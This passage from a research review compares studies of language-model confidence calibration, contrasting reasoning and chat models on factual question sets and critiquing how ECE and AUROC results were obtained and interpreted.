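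The two have different effects on ranking. Removing hedges raised AUROC from 0.763 to 0.837 on TriviaQA, so the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better without them. For nearly every answer on that set, the model stated either 95% confidence, and was generally right, or 65%, and was generally wrong. The hedges had evidently lowered confidence on many right answers too, as with the Danish order. This fits Gani and colleagues' later finding that hesitant wording is a poor indicator of a small model's internal confidence.

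Removing the alternatives as well lowered AUROC to 0.734. The alternatives therefore seem to contain much of the information about which answers are wrong, while the hedges mainly lower overall confidence. This conclusion is tentative because the rewritten text is also much shorter, and the researchers did not test reasoning of the original length that considers no alternatives.

### Showing ordinary models how to think slowly

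If slow thinking improves calibration, it should also help models that weren't trained to do it. To test this, the researchers added three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning, from TriviaQA questions outside the test, to the ordinary models' prompts. The paper compares the results with those from the two-turn prompt. The ordinary models had mostly done worse than usual with that prompt, so the table also includes their one-turn results.

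| Model | Question set | ECE: one turn | Two turns | With examples | AUROC: one turn | Two turns | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.769 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| | NonambigQA | 0.297 | 0.309 | 0.269 | 0.720 | 0.658 | 0.696 |
| GLM-4-32B | TriviaQA | 0.084 | 0.150 | 0.029 | 0.675 | 0.631 | 0.796 |
| | NonambigQA | 0.246 | 0.338 | 0.126 | 0.643 | 0.573 | 0.715 |
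| EXAONE-3.5-32B | TriviaQA | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.749 | 0.712 | 0.798 |
| | NonambigQA | 0.302 | 0.326 | 0.279 | 0.721 | 0.670 | 0.759 |

GLM-4-32B improved most. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, matching the GLM reasoning model, and its ECE on NonambigQA was much lower than the reasoning model's 0.209. A model can evidently state its confidence much more accurately without further training.

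The improvement from the examples is smaller when the baseline is the one-turn prompt. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA then starts at 0.084 instead of 0.150. The Qwen model's ECE falls from 0.129 to 0.091, which closes less than half the gap to the distilled model's 0.042. On NonambigQA, the Qwen model's AUROC is lower with the examples than with the one-turn prompt.

Yoon and colleagues overstate what this test shows when they describe it in the published abstract as "fully isolating slow thinking as the source of the calibration gains". Examples can also help a model by, for instance, making the task clearer or showing that lower confidence is acceptable. To rule this out, they would have needed to give the same models three examples of straightforward reasoning as well. The results for Qwen3 with reasoning on and off are better evidence that the reasoning itself makes the difference, though they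 don't identify which part of it does.

### Longer thinking, larger models and low confidence

Since calibration improved as the reasoning went on, the researchers tested whether still more reasoning would help. For several rounds, they added "Wait," to the end of the model's reasoning to make it continue. This did not reliably improve the Brier score on NonambigQA. They suggest that the quality of slow thinking matters more than the quantity.

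A model forced to continue with "Wait" may not think of anything new, and may fall into the flaw repetition that Yao and colleagues described. *Think Just Enough* (2026), by Kim, Lee and Kim, adjusts the length of reasoning using the model's own assessment of its confidence. It notes that models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes stop before they reach a correct answer.

Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts at different sizes on NonambigQA, and the reasoning models' advantage in Brier score grew with model size. This agrees with the better results of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on rare facts. But the trend comes from one set of fairly familiar questions, so it doesn't show how large a model must be before reasoning helps on rare ones.

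The reasoning models also seldom stated a confidence below 55%. That matters little on TriviaQA, where R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 73% of the time. On NonambigQA, its accuracy was 24 points lower, at 49%, but its implied confidence was only about 8 points lower, and its ECE was more than four times as high.

### Confidence as a summary of the alternatives

Also in May 2025, Podolak and Verma's *Read Your Own Mind* offered an explanation of why reasoning might help. It compared a DeepSeek model's stated confidence with semantic entropy, the variation in meaning among its repeated answers. The paper later appeared at a workshop on uncertainty in language processing.

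Semantic entropy was the more reliable measure, and the researchers suspected this was because it uses more computation. A single short answer shows only one of the answers the model might have given. A long piece of reasoning might provide similar information to many short answers, because the model can mention several candidates before choosing one.

To test this, Podolak and Verma made the model write a long chain of thought before its answer. Its stated confidence became much more useful, even on simple factual questions that don't normally need reasoning. This is consistent with the finding that adding "Wait," is unreliable, because that test extended reasoning that was already long, while Podolak and Verma added long reasoning where the model would otherwise have answered at once.

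They then gave the reasoning to a second model, which estimated the confidence from that text alone. Its estimates were very similar to the first model's stated confidence. The researchers suggest that stated confidence may be just a summary of the alternatives that came up during the reasoning. If so, the first model would need no special insight into its own knowledge, because any reader could see whether it kept returning to one answer or switched between several.

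The editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues supports this view. The model and its knowledge were the same in every version, but its confidence rose when the researchers removed the alternatives from the text. The second model's estimates are less conclusive, because it may already know the answers to many simple questions and use that knowledge as well as the text.

If the explanation is right, reasoning improves stated confidence only when a model that lacks a fact generates competing answers. It could choose between three well-known Athenians for the question about the council of 500, but Algiers may be the only answer it generates for the question about the minor Algerian painter.

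## Why one distilled model looks calibrated in one study and overconfident in another

Yoon et al. and Zeng et al. both compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the chatbot built on the same base model. The distilled model was much less overconfident than the chatbot on ordinary trivia but more overconfident on rare facts. Both results can be right, because the two groups asked for confidence in different ways, used questions of very different difficulty, and differed in how they treated questions the models declined to answer.

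### A class, a phrase or a number

In their main test, Yoon and colleagues asked the models to choose from ten classes, each a phrase with a range of probabilities, while Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage. But Yoon and colleagues also repeated their factual questions asking for a phrase without its range, and again asking for a number without any classes. The table gives the two models' ECE for each request.

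| Request | Question set | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase with range | TriviaQA | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.087 |
| | NonambigQA | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.102 |
| Phrase only | TriviaQA | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| | NonambigQA | 0.259 | 0.219 | 0.040 |
| Bare number | TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.011 |
| | NonambigQA | 0.374 | 0.380 | −0.006 |

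When the models state their confidence as a bare number, the distilled model's advantage nearly vanishes on TriviaQA and becomes a tiny disadvantage on NonambigQA. Neither difference is bigger than the variation Yoon and colleagues saw when they resampled their questions. So with the kind of request Zeng and colleagues used, the distilled model had no clear lead in ECE even on ordinary trivia.

The advantage over the ordinary model also shrank for two of the other three reasoning models. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1, the reasoning version of GLM-4-32B, had an ECE of 0.306, compared with 0.217 for the ordinary model. Qwen3-32B had nearly the same ECE with reasoning on (0.380) as with it off (0.379). But EXAONE-Deep's small advantage grew slightly on both sets, and its ECE on NonambigQA was 0.330, compared with 0.357 for the ordinary model. On TriviaQA, all four reasoning models still had the lower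 ECE.

Yoon and colleagues consider asking for confidence as a bare number a poor method, because it made nearly every model's calibration worse. That is a sensible reason to avoid it when designing a prompt, but many other researchers ask for a number, so the paper's main result doesn't apply to their studies.

The paper doesn't report average confidence, but adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of it. For the distilled model, the sum rises from 77% with labelled classes to about 91% with bare numbers on TriviaQA, and from 69% to 86% on NonambigQA. For the instruction-tuned model, it rises about half as much, from 85% to 92% and from 81% to 90%. Scoring explains part of the rise, but at most five points, because the top class counts as 95% while a bare number can be 100%.

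The wording of the confidence options may explain most of the difference between the studies. A model that has just written that it is fairly confident but not certain can pick a matching phrase from a list of ten. With phrases alone, the distilled model's implied confidence was 77% and 70%, almost the same as with the labelled classes. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has tested it directly.

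Several papers from 2026 also suggest that a number from 0 to 100 is a crude measure of confidence. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models use only a few round values, which leaves most ECE bins sparse or empty and makes the ECE estimate unreliable. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number and, separately, for one of five labels. The two answers had a rank correlation of only 0.126, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reason is that 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate.

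*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports only minor differences between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on TriviaQA and two other sets of short questions. It suggests that such questions need too little multi-step reasoning to reveal a difference between the two kinds of model. This finding agrees with the bare-number ECE, but Yoon and colleagues found large differences in the ranking of answers.

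When the models stated their confidence as bare numbers, the distilled model's AUROC was 0.806 on TriviaQA and 0.770 on NonambigQA, compared with 0.735 and 0.672 for the instruction-tuned model. Its lead was several times larger than with labelled classes. On average, the reasoning models were about as overconfident as ordinary models, but all four ranked their answers better than their counterparts on both datasets, which made their numbers more useful for picking out wrong answers. They also had better Brier scores in seven of the eight comparisons.

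*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. Ordinary chat models stated a confidence that was a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. The reasoning models' stated confidence also correlated more strongly with their actual chance of being right. On one of the paper's question sets, DeepSeek-R1 gave more finely graded estimates than smaller reasoning models.

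The form of the request doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, the distilled model should also have ranked its answers better than the instruction-tuned model did in Zeng and colleagues' study, but its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.611, compared with 0.615 for the instruction-tuned model.

### From familiar facts to rare ones

The next table combines results from the four factual question sets on which the two groups asked for confidence as a number. Arrows run from the instruction-tuned model to the distilled one. The last column is calculated from the published figures and appears in neither paper.

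| Question set | Study | Distilled model's accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Distilled model's accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon and colleagues | 72.1% | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 | 90.5% |
| NonambigQA | Yoon and colleagues | 47.7% | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 | 85.7% |
| FreshQA | Zeng and colleagues | 36.3% | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 | 84.6% |
| SimpleQA | Zeng and colleagues | 7.3% | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 | 77.5% |

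The last column gives an upper bound on the distilled model's mean confidence. The actual mean is probably close to this bound on SimpleQA but could be lower on TriviaQA.

The distilled model's accuracy is 65 points lower on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA, but its confidence is at most about 13 points lower. This mismatch is the main reason its ECE is 0.70 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.18 on TriviaQA.

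The distilled model's confidence also gets worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones when the facts are rare. On FreshQA, where the model still answered over a third of the questions correctly, its AUROC was higher than the instruction-tuned model's, as it was on Yoon and colleagues' questions. On SimpleQA that lead disappeared, as one would expect if reasoning helps only when it brings up competing answers.

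The table combines two studies, and some of the fall in confidence between them may be unrelated to knowledge. Zeng and colleagues' prompt gave 80% as an example confidence, which could by itself have pulled a mean of about 90% down towards 80%. The studies also used different samples and different token limits, 4,096 on factual questions in one and 32,000 in the other.

Another difference is that Yoon and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, while Zeng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which adds some randomness. This probably matters less, because the distilled model kept most of its advantage in ECE when Yoon and colleagues also sampled at 0.6.

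Comparisons within each study avoid these problems, and they also show that the distilled model's implied confidence falls much less than its accuracy. Accuracy fell by 24 points from TriviaQA to NonambigQA, while implied confidence fell by 5. Accuracy fell by 29 points from FreshQA to SimpleQA, and implied confidence fell by 7.

The full-size DeepSeek-R1 behaved very differently on the second pair. Its accuracy fell from 53.5% to 29.7%, and its implied confidence fell almost as far, from about 84% to 62%. Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which adds reinforcement learning to the distilled model, was in between. Its confidence fell 11 points while its accuracy fell 29. FreshQA and SimpleQA differ in more than difficulty, because some FreshQA answers change over time. But R1 and the distilled model answered the same questions, so the contrast between them is good evidence that R1's confidence responds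 more to missing knowledge.

Harder questions raise the ECE of any overconfident model, so difficulty alone can't explain why the two 32-billion-parameter models swapped places in calibration. The instruction-tuned model's confidence must have fallen further than the distilled model's, and the published figures suggest that it did. The instruction-tuned model's implied confidence fell from 90% with bare numbers on NonambigQA to 76.5% on the questions that both models attempted in Zeng and colleagues' study. The distilled model's fell only from 86% to 81.5%, although the two models were about equally accurate on the shared questions.

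This comparison sets a result from one study against a result from the other, so the 80% example could again be part of the reason, if the instruction-tuned model was more likely to copy it.

### Questions that the instruction-tuned model declined

The instruction-tuned model also had an easier set of questions in one study than in the other. Zeng and colleagues computed ECE only over attempted questions, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined about half of SimpleQA and FreshQA. Yoon and colleagues asked again until they could extract both an answer and a confidence in the required format, so the model could not decline.

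On the questions that both models attempted, the distilled model's ECE was 0.64, which was 0.05 higher than the other model's. About half of the questions the distilled model attempted were ones that only it attempted, and including them raises its ECE to about 0.68 and the gap to about 0.09. A little more than half of the gap therefore remains when only shared questions are counted, and at 14 billion parameters practically all of it remains.

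It is harder to say how well calibrated the instruction-tuned model would have been if it had been forced to answer every question. If it had got 3.7% of the declined questions right, as the distilled model did, it would have needed to state about 80% confidence on them to match the distilled model's overall ECE of 0.68. That seems unlikely, because it stated only 76.5% confidence on the questions it did answer.

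But a model's refusals don't always match its stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues gave their models one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. The instruction-tuned model might therefore have declined a question and still stated 90% confidence if it had been required to give a number.

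### Comparing models at equal accuracy

By June 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, could cite both studies and describe the evidence on factual questions as mixed. Their own concern was the effect of accuracy on ECE, and they proposed three ways to remove it:

- Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Give more weight to the more accurate model's wrong answers until its weighted accuracy matches the other model's.
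- Have both models rate the same pool of candidate answers.

Yang and colleagues applied these methods to Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models with reasoning on and off, or at different reasoning settings. The five question sets included TriviaQA and FreshQA. Rankings changed often, and for stated confidence, the first two methods reversed at least half of them in some settings. Yang and colleagues conclude that some of the calibration benefit credited to thinking comes from better answers.

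That warning applies to many comparisons, including R1 against DeepSeek-V3, but it doesn't resolve this conflict. The distilled and instruction-tuned models were about equally accurate on both TriviaQA and Zeng and colleagues' shared questions, so there was little difference in accuracy to correct for.

Reweighting can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but giving its wrong answers enough extra weight to lower its accuracy to 50% raises its ECE from 0 to 0.40. A second model that is right half the time and always states 60% has an ECE of 0.10, so it now looks better calibrated than the first. Some of the reversals may come from this effect rather than from a flaw in the original ranking.

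The questions that both models got wrong are more useful here, because each model's stated confidence on them would show directly how it behaves when it lacks a fact. Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues reported that confidence.

### How much each explanation accounts for

A rough calculation can estimate how much each of the three explanations contributes to the conflict. On NonambigQA with labelled classes, the distilled model was ahead by 0.102. Asking for a bare number put it behind by 0.006. Moving to the questions both models attempted in Zeng and colleagues' study put it behind by 0.049, and adding the questions only it attempted widened the deficit to about 0.09. The form of the request therefore accounts for a little over half of the swing, the change of questions for almost a quarter, and the questions the other model declined for a fifth. If the calculation starts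 from TriviaQA instead, the shares are about 43%, 34% and 22%.

The form of the request is therefore the largest factor in why the two models changed places. It is also the best supported of the three explanations, because Yoon and colleagues changed the request while keeping the models and questions the same. The estimated effect of changing the questions is much less certain, since it also includes every other difference between the two studies. But the difficulty of the questions is by far the main reason the distilled model's ECE reached 0.70 on SimpleQA.

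To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the prompt, researchers would need to use the same prompt on common and rare facts. Ghosh and colleagues did this with SimpleQA and with the most and least popular fifths of PopQA, which can be sorted by the popularity of each question's subject. However, the models they tested had at most 7 billion parameters and no training to reason at length, and Ghosh and colleagues pooled the correlations between numbers and labels over all their question sets, including mathematics, so their results can't show how a distilled reasoning model would respond.

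So it remains unknown whether labelled classes would make R1-Distill-Qwen-32B less overconfident about rare facts, or whether it would then do better than its instruction-tuned counterpart. They would probably not make it well calibrated. On NonambigQA, its implied confidence was 17 points lower with labelled classes than with bare numbers. The same drop on SimpleQA would lower its confidence from about 77% to 60%. Since 7% of its answers there were right, its ECE would still be about 0.53.

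## June 2025 to 2026: longer thinking and newer models

Changing the form of the request would probably leave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B overconfident about rare facts. Another possible remedy is to let a model think for longer. Several newer reasoning models have a thinking budget, a setting that limits how much reasoning text they can write before answering. A larger budget often raises accuracy in mathematics and science, but on hard factual questions it seems to raise confidence more than accuracy.

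### Four reasoning models on five question sets

Mei and colleagues at Princeton tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They posted their results in June 2025 and published them in March 2026 at EACL, a language-processing conference. The questions came from five sets, four of them multiple choice. All four models got more than 90% right on two of the multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The other two, GPQA and StrategyQA, were harder. The fifth set was SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions, where a model has to produce the answer itself.

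The researchers asked for confidence only as a number from 0 to 100, because words for confidence are understood differently across cultures. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, asking for a number removed most of the reasoning models' advantage in ECE. The sample prompt for SimpleQA shows an answer with 80% confidence, as Zeng and colleagues' prompts did, so some models may have copied that number. Refusals can't have affected the scores much, since every model gave a usable reply to more than 97% of the questions.

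All four models were overconfident. On the three harder sets combined, they typically stated more than 85% confidence, and according to the 2025 preprint, this was especially common when they were wrong. Gemini and o3-mini stated 85% to 100% confidence for most of their answers. R1 was less overconfident, and its largest errors came when it stated 70% to 80% confidence. Claude was the best calibrated overall.

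On SimpleQA alone, every model answered less than 40% of the questions correctly, and calibration was poor. Claude again did best, although R1 was ahead of it on GPQA and StrategyQA. The paper's text gives no exact ECE for SimpleQA, but a model that averages 85% confidence with less than 40% accuracy must have an ECE above 0.45.

Mei and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning models are well calibrated on "knowledge-retrieval tasks". That fits ARC-Challenge and MMLU but not SimpleQA, which tests recall most directly. On the first two, even a model that always stated 95% confidence would look well calibrated because it would nearly always be right.

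The researchers correlated each model's accuracy with its ECE over the five sets to see how far calibration depends on accuracy. The correlation was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude. They interpret a strong negative correlation as a sign that a model stays confident when its accuracy falls. But a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% to 30% over three sets while its confidence falls from 95% to 80% to 65%, its ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.20 to 0.35. The correlation is then exactly −1, even though the model's confidence fell by 30 points. Gemini's result therefore doesn't prove that its confidence was unaffected by difficulty, and with five points per model, the difference between Gemini and Claude is uncertain.

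### From low to high effort

The researchers varied the thinking budget for only two of the models, because R1 and Gemini did not support the setting well enough. For o3-mini they used OpenAI's low, medium and high levels. They estimated how many tokens each level represented and gave Claude matching budgets. On average over the two models, going from low to high effort had a different effect on each of the harder sets:

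- On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5.
- On StrategyQA, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by considerably more.

Accuracy plus ECE again gives a rough estimate of mean confidence. On GPQA, confidence rose by about 5 points while accuracy rose by almost 11, so ECE fell. On SimpleQA, accuracy and ECE both rose, so confidence must have risen by more than ECE did. More thinking apparently made the models more confident on both sets, and calibration improved only where accuracy rose faster than confidence. This also explains why Mei and colleagues can report that longer reasoning improves calibration on average yet conclude that it makes models more overconfident.

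Their explanation is that longer reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought. They also suggest that it concentrates the model's probability on the most likely continuation, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the token probabilities.

A difference in method may explain why Mei and colleagues' SimpleQA result seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that calibration on trivia improved steadily as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned. Yoon and colleagues compared the start of normal reasoning with its end, while Mei and colleagues compared one amount of reasoning with a larger one. When Yoon and colleagues forced the model to continue past the normal end, its Brier score did not reliably improve. Both results make sense if a model mentions most of the rival answers it can think of early on and then mainly repeats itself, but neither group tested that directly.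 The questions also differed. Trivia questions are much more likely than SimpleQA questions to have several candidate answers the model knows something about.

### Questions that a model always got wrong

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model answered wrongly at all three effort levels. ECE on these questions rose from low to high effort, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

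On such questions, ECE is simply the average stated confidence. Accuracy is zero in every bin, so the formula reduces to

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |0 − confₘ| = mean stated confidence

A rise of 7 points therefore means that o3-mini became 7 points more confident, for example from 80% to 87%, in answers that were wrong at every level. The size of the ECE on these questions is not evidence of poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident if researchers keep only its wrong answers.

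The change in confidence is more informative than its absolute level, because the questions are the same at each effort setting and extra thinking never led to a right answer. The researchers compare this change with the result of a 2006 psychology study by Shynkaruk and Thompson, in which people given more time became more confident even when they didn't change their answers.

But the result doesn't show whether longer thinking made o3-mini's confidence less useful for spotting errors. If, for example, its confidence rose from 80% to 95% in right answers and from 70% to 77% in wrong ones, the gap between them would have widened from 10 points to 18, and a user could pick out the wrong answers more easily. AUROC would help settle this, but Mei and colleagues measured calibration only with ECE and the maximum calibration error.

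Claude's smaller rise suggests that longer thinking doesn't affect all models equally. Size could be one reason, since o3-mini is a small model, but the two models also come from different companies and differ in their training.

### Having a model review its reasoning

In another experiment, Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh session of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The second session could change the confidence but not the answer. The researchers tested three versions of the instructions. The first was neutral, and the second told the model to find flaws in the reasoning. The third and harshest also told it to find flaws, but left out the confidence stated in the first session.

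One of their SimpleQA examples asks in what year the painter Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The model reasoned from the artists' biographies and answered 1961, with a stated confidence of 75%, but the correct answer is 1969. When told to look for flaws, the model noted that the date was only a guess based on biography and lowered its confidence to 20%.

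Average ECE on SimpleQA rose with the neutral instruction and fell substantially with both instructions to find flaws. The rise agrees with Zeng and colleagues' finding that R1 became far more overconfident about rare facts when shown its finished solution and asked how sure it was.

The average combines opposite effects. Review improved calibration for R1 and o3-mini, most on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident, particularly on SimpleQA and StrategyQA. The share of Claude's answers given with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. On one GPQA chemistry question, Claude gave a wrong answer with 90% confidence and raised this to 95% after each of the three reviews. o3-mini gave a different wrong answer to the same question with 95% confidence. It stayed at 95% after the neutral review but dropped to 75% and 80% after the two reviews that instructed it to find flaws.

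Instructions to find flaws may not have made R1 and o3-mini much better at identifying their own errors. The instructions may have lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike. On a question set where a model is usually wrong but states high confidence, any general reduction in confidence lowers ECE, even if the answers' ranking by confidence stays the same. Consistent with this, the harshest instruction slightly raised average ECE on StrategyQA, where the models were right much more often.

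The form of the question also mattered less than it had for ordinary models. Asking the four models to reason step by step made little difference, presumably because they do so anyway. Asking for five guesses, each with a confidence, lowered ECE for R1, o3-mini and Gemini without much changing their accuracy. It made Claude, again the exception, less accurate and less well calibrated.

### Judging how sure scientists are

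*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) varied the thinking budget over a much wider range. It measured a different kind of confidence, so despite its title, its results don't directly show whether longer thinking helps.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, labels many statements in its reports with terms such as "medium confidence" or "high confidence". The labels reflect how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and had models guess them from four options. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess how the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified substances and exposures, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic".

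A model's confidence in its own answer is different from its estimate of the IPCC's confidence in a statement. For example, a model could correctly guess that the IPCC has low confidence in a statement and be 99% sure of that guess. The researchers never asked how sure the model was, so their results bear only indirectly on stated confidence. They show whether longer thinking makes a model overestimate how certain a claim is, given the evidence.

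Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On the climate statements, it predicted 41.7% of the labels correctly with no thinking. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a budget between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget. On the cancer classifications, thinking lowered accuracy from 66.9% to about 62%.

Gemini also overestimated certainty more when it thought for longer. Lacombe and colleagues converted the climate labels to a scale from 0 to 3 and compared the average guess with the average true label. Gemini's average guess was 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens of thinking. On the cancer classifications, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

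The claim in the paper's abstract that larger budgets "consistently" impair calibration is too strong. Accuracy on the climate statements first rose, then fell, then recovered. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so the early gain could be chance. Even the fall from 45.0% to 35.7% compares the best of many budgets with the worst. A more cautious conclusion is that accuracy was no higher with thousands of extra tokens than with none.

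Web search had a far larger effect. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence limits models more than their ability to reason does. But the models may simply have found the labels online, since the dataset's statements come from IPCC reports, which print each label in brackets after its statement. If so, the gain shows only that looking up an answer is more accurate than guessing it. Search may still help with a question about a minor painter's birthplace, if some web page gives it, but it doesn't make the model a better judge of what it remembers.

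### Asking for more reasoning in the prompt

A model without a thinking budget can still reason at greater length if prompted to. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) tested this with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 47 trick questions on topics such as counting, logic and spatial reasoning, and used four prompts, ranging from an instruction to answer directly to an instruction to try several approaches and check the work. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. They also tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B, but only without reasoning.

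They conclude that calibration was worst after brief reasoning. Their own figures contradict this:

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Published ECE | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.044 | 0.493 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 0.104 | between 0.25 and 0.34 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 0.050 | between 0.25 and 0.34 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 0.015 | 0.245 |

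ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Without reasoning, that gap was 0.493, so an ECE of 0.044 is impossible, as are the other three ECE values for the same reason. The last column is a better guide, if its figures are right. It suggests that the model was most overconfident when it didn't reason, and that reasoning roughly halved its overconfidence by making more of its answers right.

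Its confidence itself didn't fall. It averaged about 95% without reasoning and 98% with the most. These figures also put a minimum on its confidence in wrong answers. Even if the model stated 100% for every right answer, the whole excess of confidence over accuracy would have to come from the wrong ones, so their mean confidence must be at least

(mean confidence − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy)

This gives at least 91% without reasoning and at least 94% with the most reasoning. Overall calibration can therefore improve a great deal while stated confidence in the remaining wrong answers stays as high as before. Mei and colleagues avoid this problem by analyzing wrong answers separately.

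Hiremath and Hiremath explain overconfidence with what they call "hypothesis lock-in". A model settles on an answer in its first few words, and the rest of the text tends to support that answer because each word depends on the earlier ones. The model's confidence rises as the text becomes more consistent, even if the answer is wrong. Their formal argument assumes that reasoning can't change whether the answer is right. This was plainly false for their own questions, since accuracy rose by 28 points. The assumption is more plausible for facts the model never learned, such as a minor painter's birthplace.

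But the experiment offers little evidence for that idea. None of the questions tests recall of a rare fact, and only 42% of replies contained both a usable answer and a usable confidence. The results exclude replies in which a model hedged in words instead of giving a number, which may have made the remaining replies look more confident.

### Reasoning models and life expectancy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026) provides the clearest recent result in favour of reasoning models. It compares five reasoning models with six ordinary chat models on a new test called LifeEval. Given a person's sex and current age, a model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability, so each stated confidence can be checked against that instead of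 a single right or wrong outcome.

This table shows results for models from four companies. The "real chance" is the average probability, according to the life tables, that the model's guess falls within the stated range.

| Company | Model | Type | Mean confidence | Real chance | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.124 |
| | R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 |
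| OpenAI | GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 |
| | o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.098 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 |

Across all eleven models, ECE averaged 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Their guesses had similar real chances of being right, averaging 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models, so almost all of the difference in ECE comes from the confidence the models stated.

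The reasoning models also lowered their confidence much more as questions became harder. Guessing an age at death to within 1 year is far harder than guessing it to within 20, and the researchers measured how quickly each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. A model would score about 1 if its confidence never changed and 0 if its confidence fell exactly in step with its chance of being right. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, DeepSeek-V3 0.782 and DeepSeek-R1 0.053. The correlation between stated confidence and the real chance of being right, apparently on the same test, averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

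Most of these pairs differ in size and age as well as in reasoning training. The DeepSeek pair is the closest match because R1 and V3 come from the same base model. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an odd choice for the chat group because it can also think before answering, and Lacombe and colleagues varied its thinking budget. The prompts asked the chat models to reason step by step too, so the groups differ in whether they were trained to reason, not in whether they wrote out their reasoning.

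LifeEval also differs from questions about obscure facts because the difficulty is visible in the question, and a model can estimate its chance of being right from rough knowledge of how ages at death are distributed. That is closer to mathematics, where reasoning models perform best. To state an accurate confidence in a minor painter's birthplace, a model has to judge whether it ever learned the fact, which it can't work out by calculation.

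The paper includes two sets of factual questions, BoolQ (true-or-false) and SciQ (multiple-choice science). On SciQ, every model except the small Llama-3.1-8B was underconfident, so models can err in that direction when questions are easy and the correct answer is among the options. Neither set requires a model to produce a rare fact unaided. The researchers kept only the questions that all the models had answered in a usable form, and left out 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". The results therefore don't show how the models behave on questions they would otherwise decline.

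### Large and small models of one family

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, April 2026) tested large and small reasoning models from the same companies at low, medium and high effort. It covers newer models than the other studies here, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

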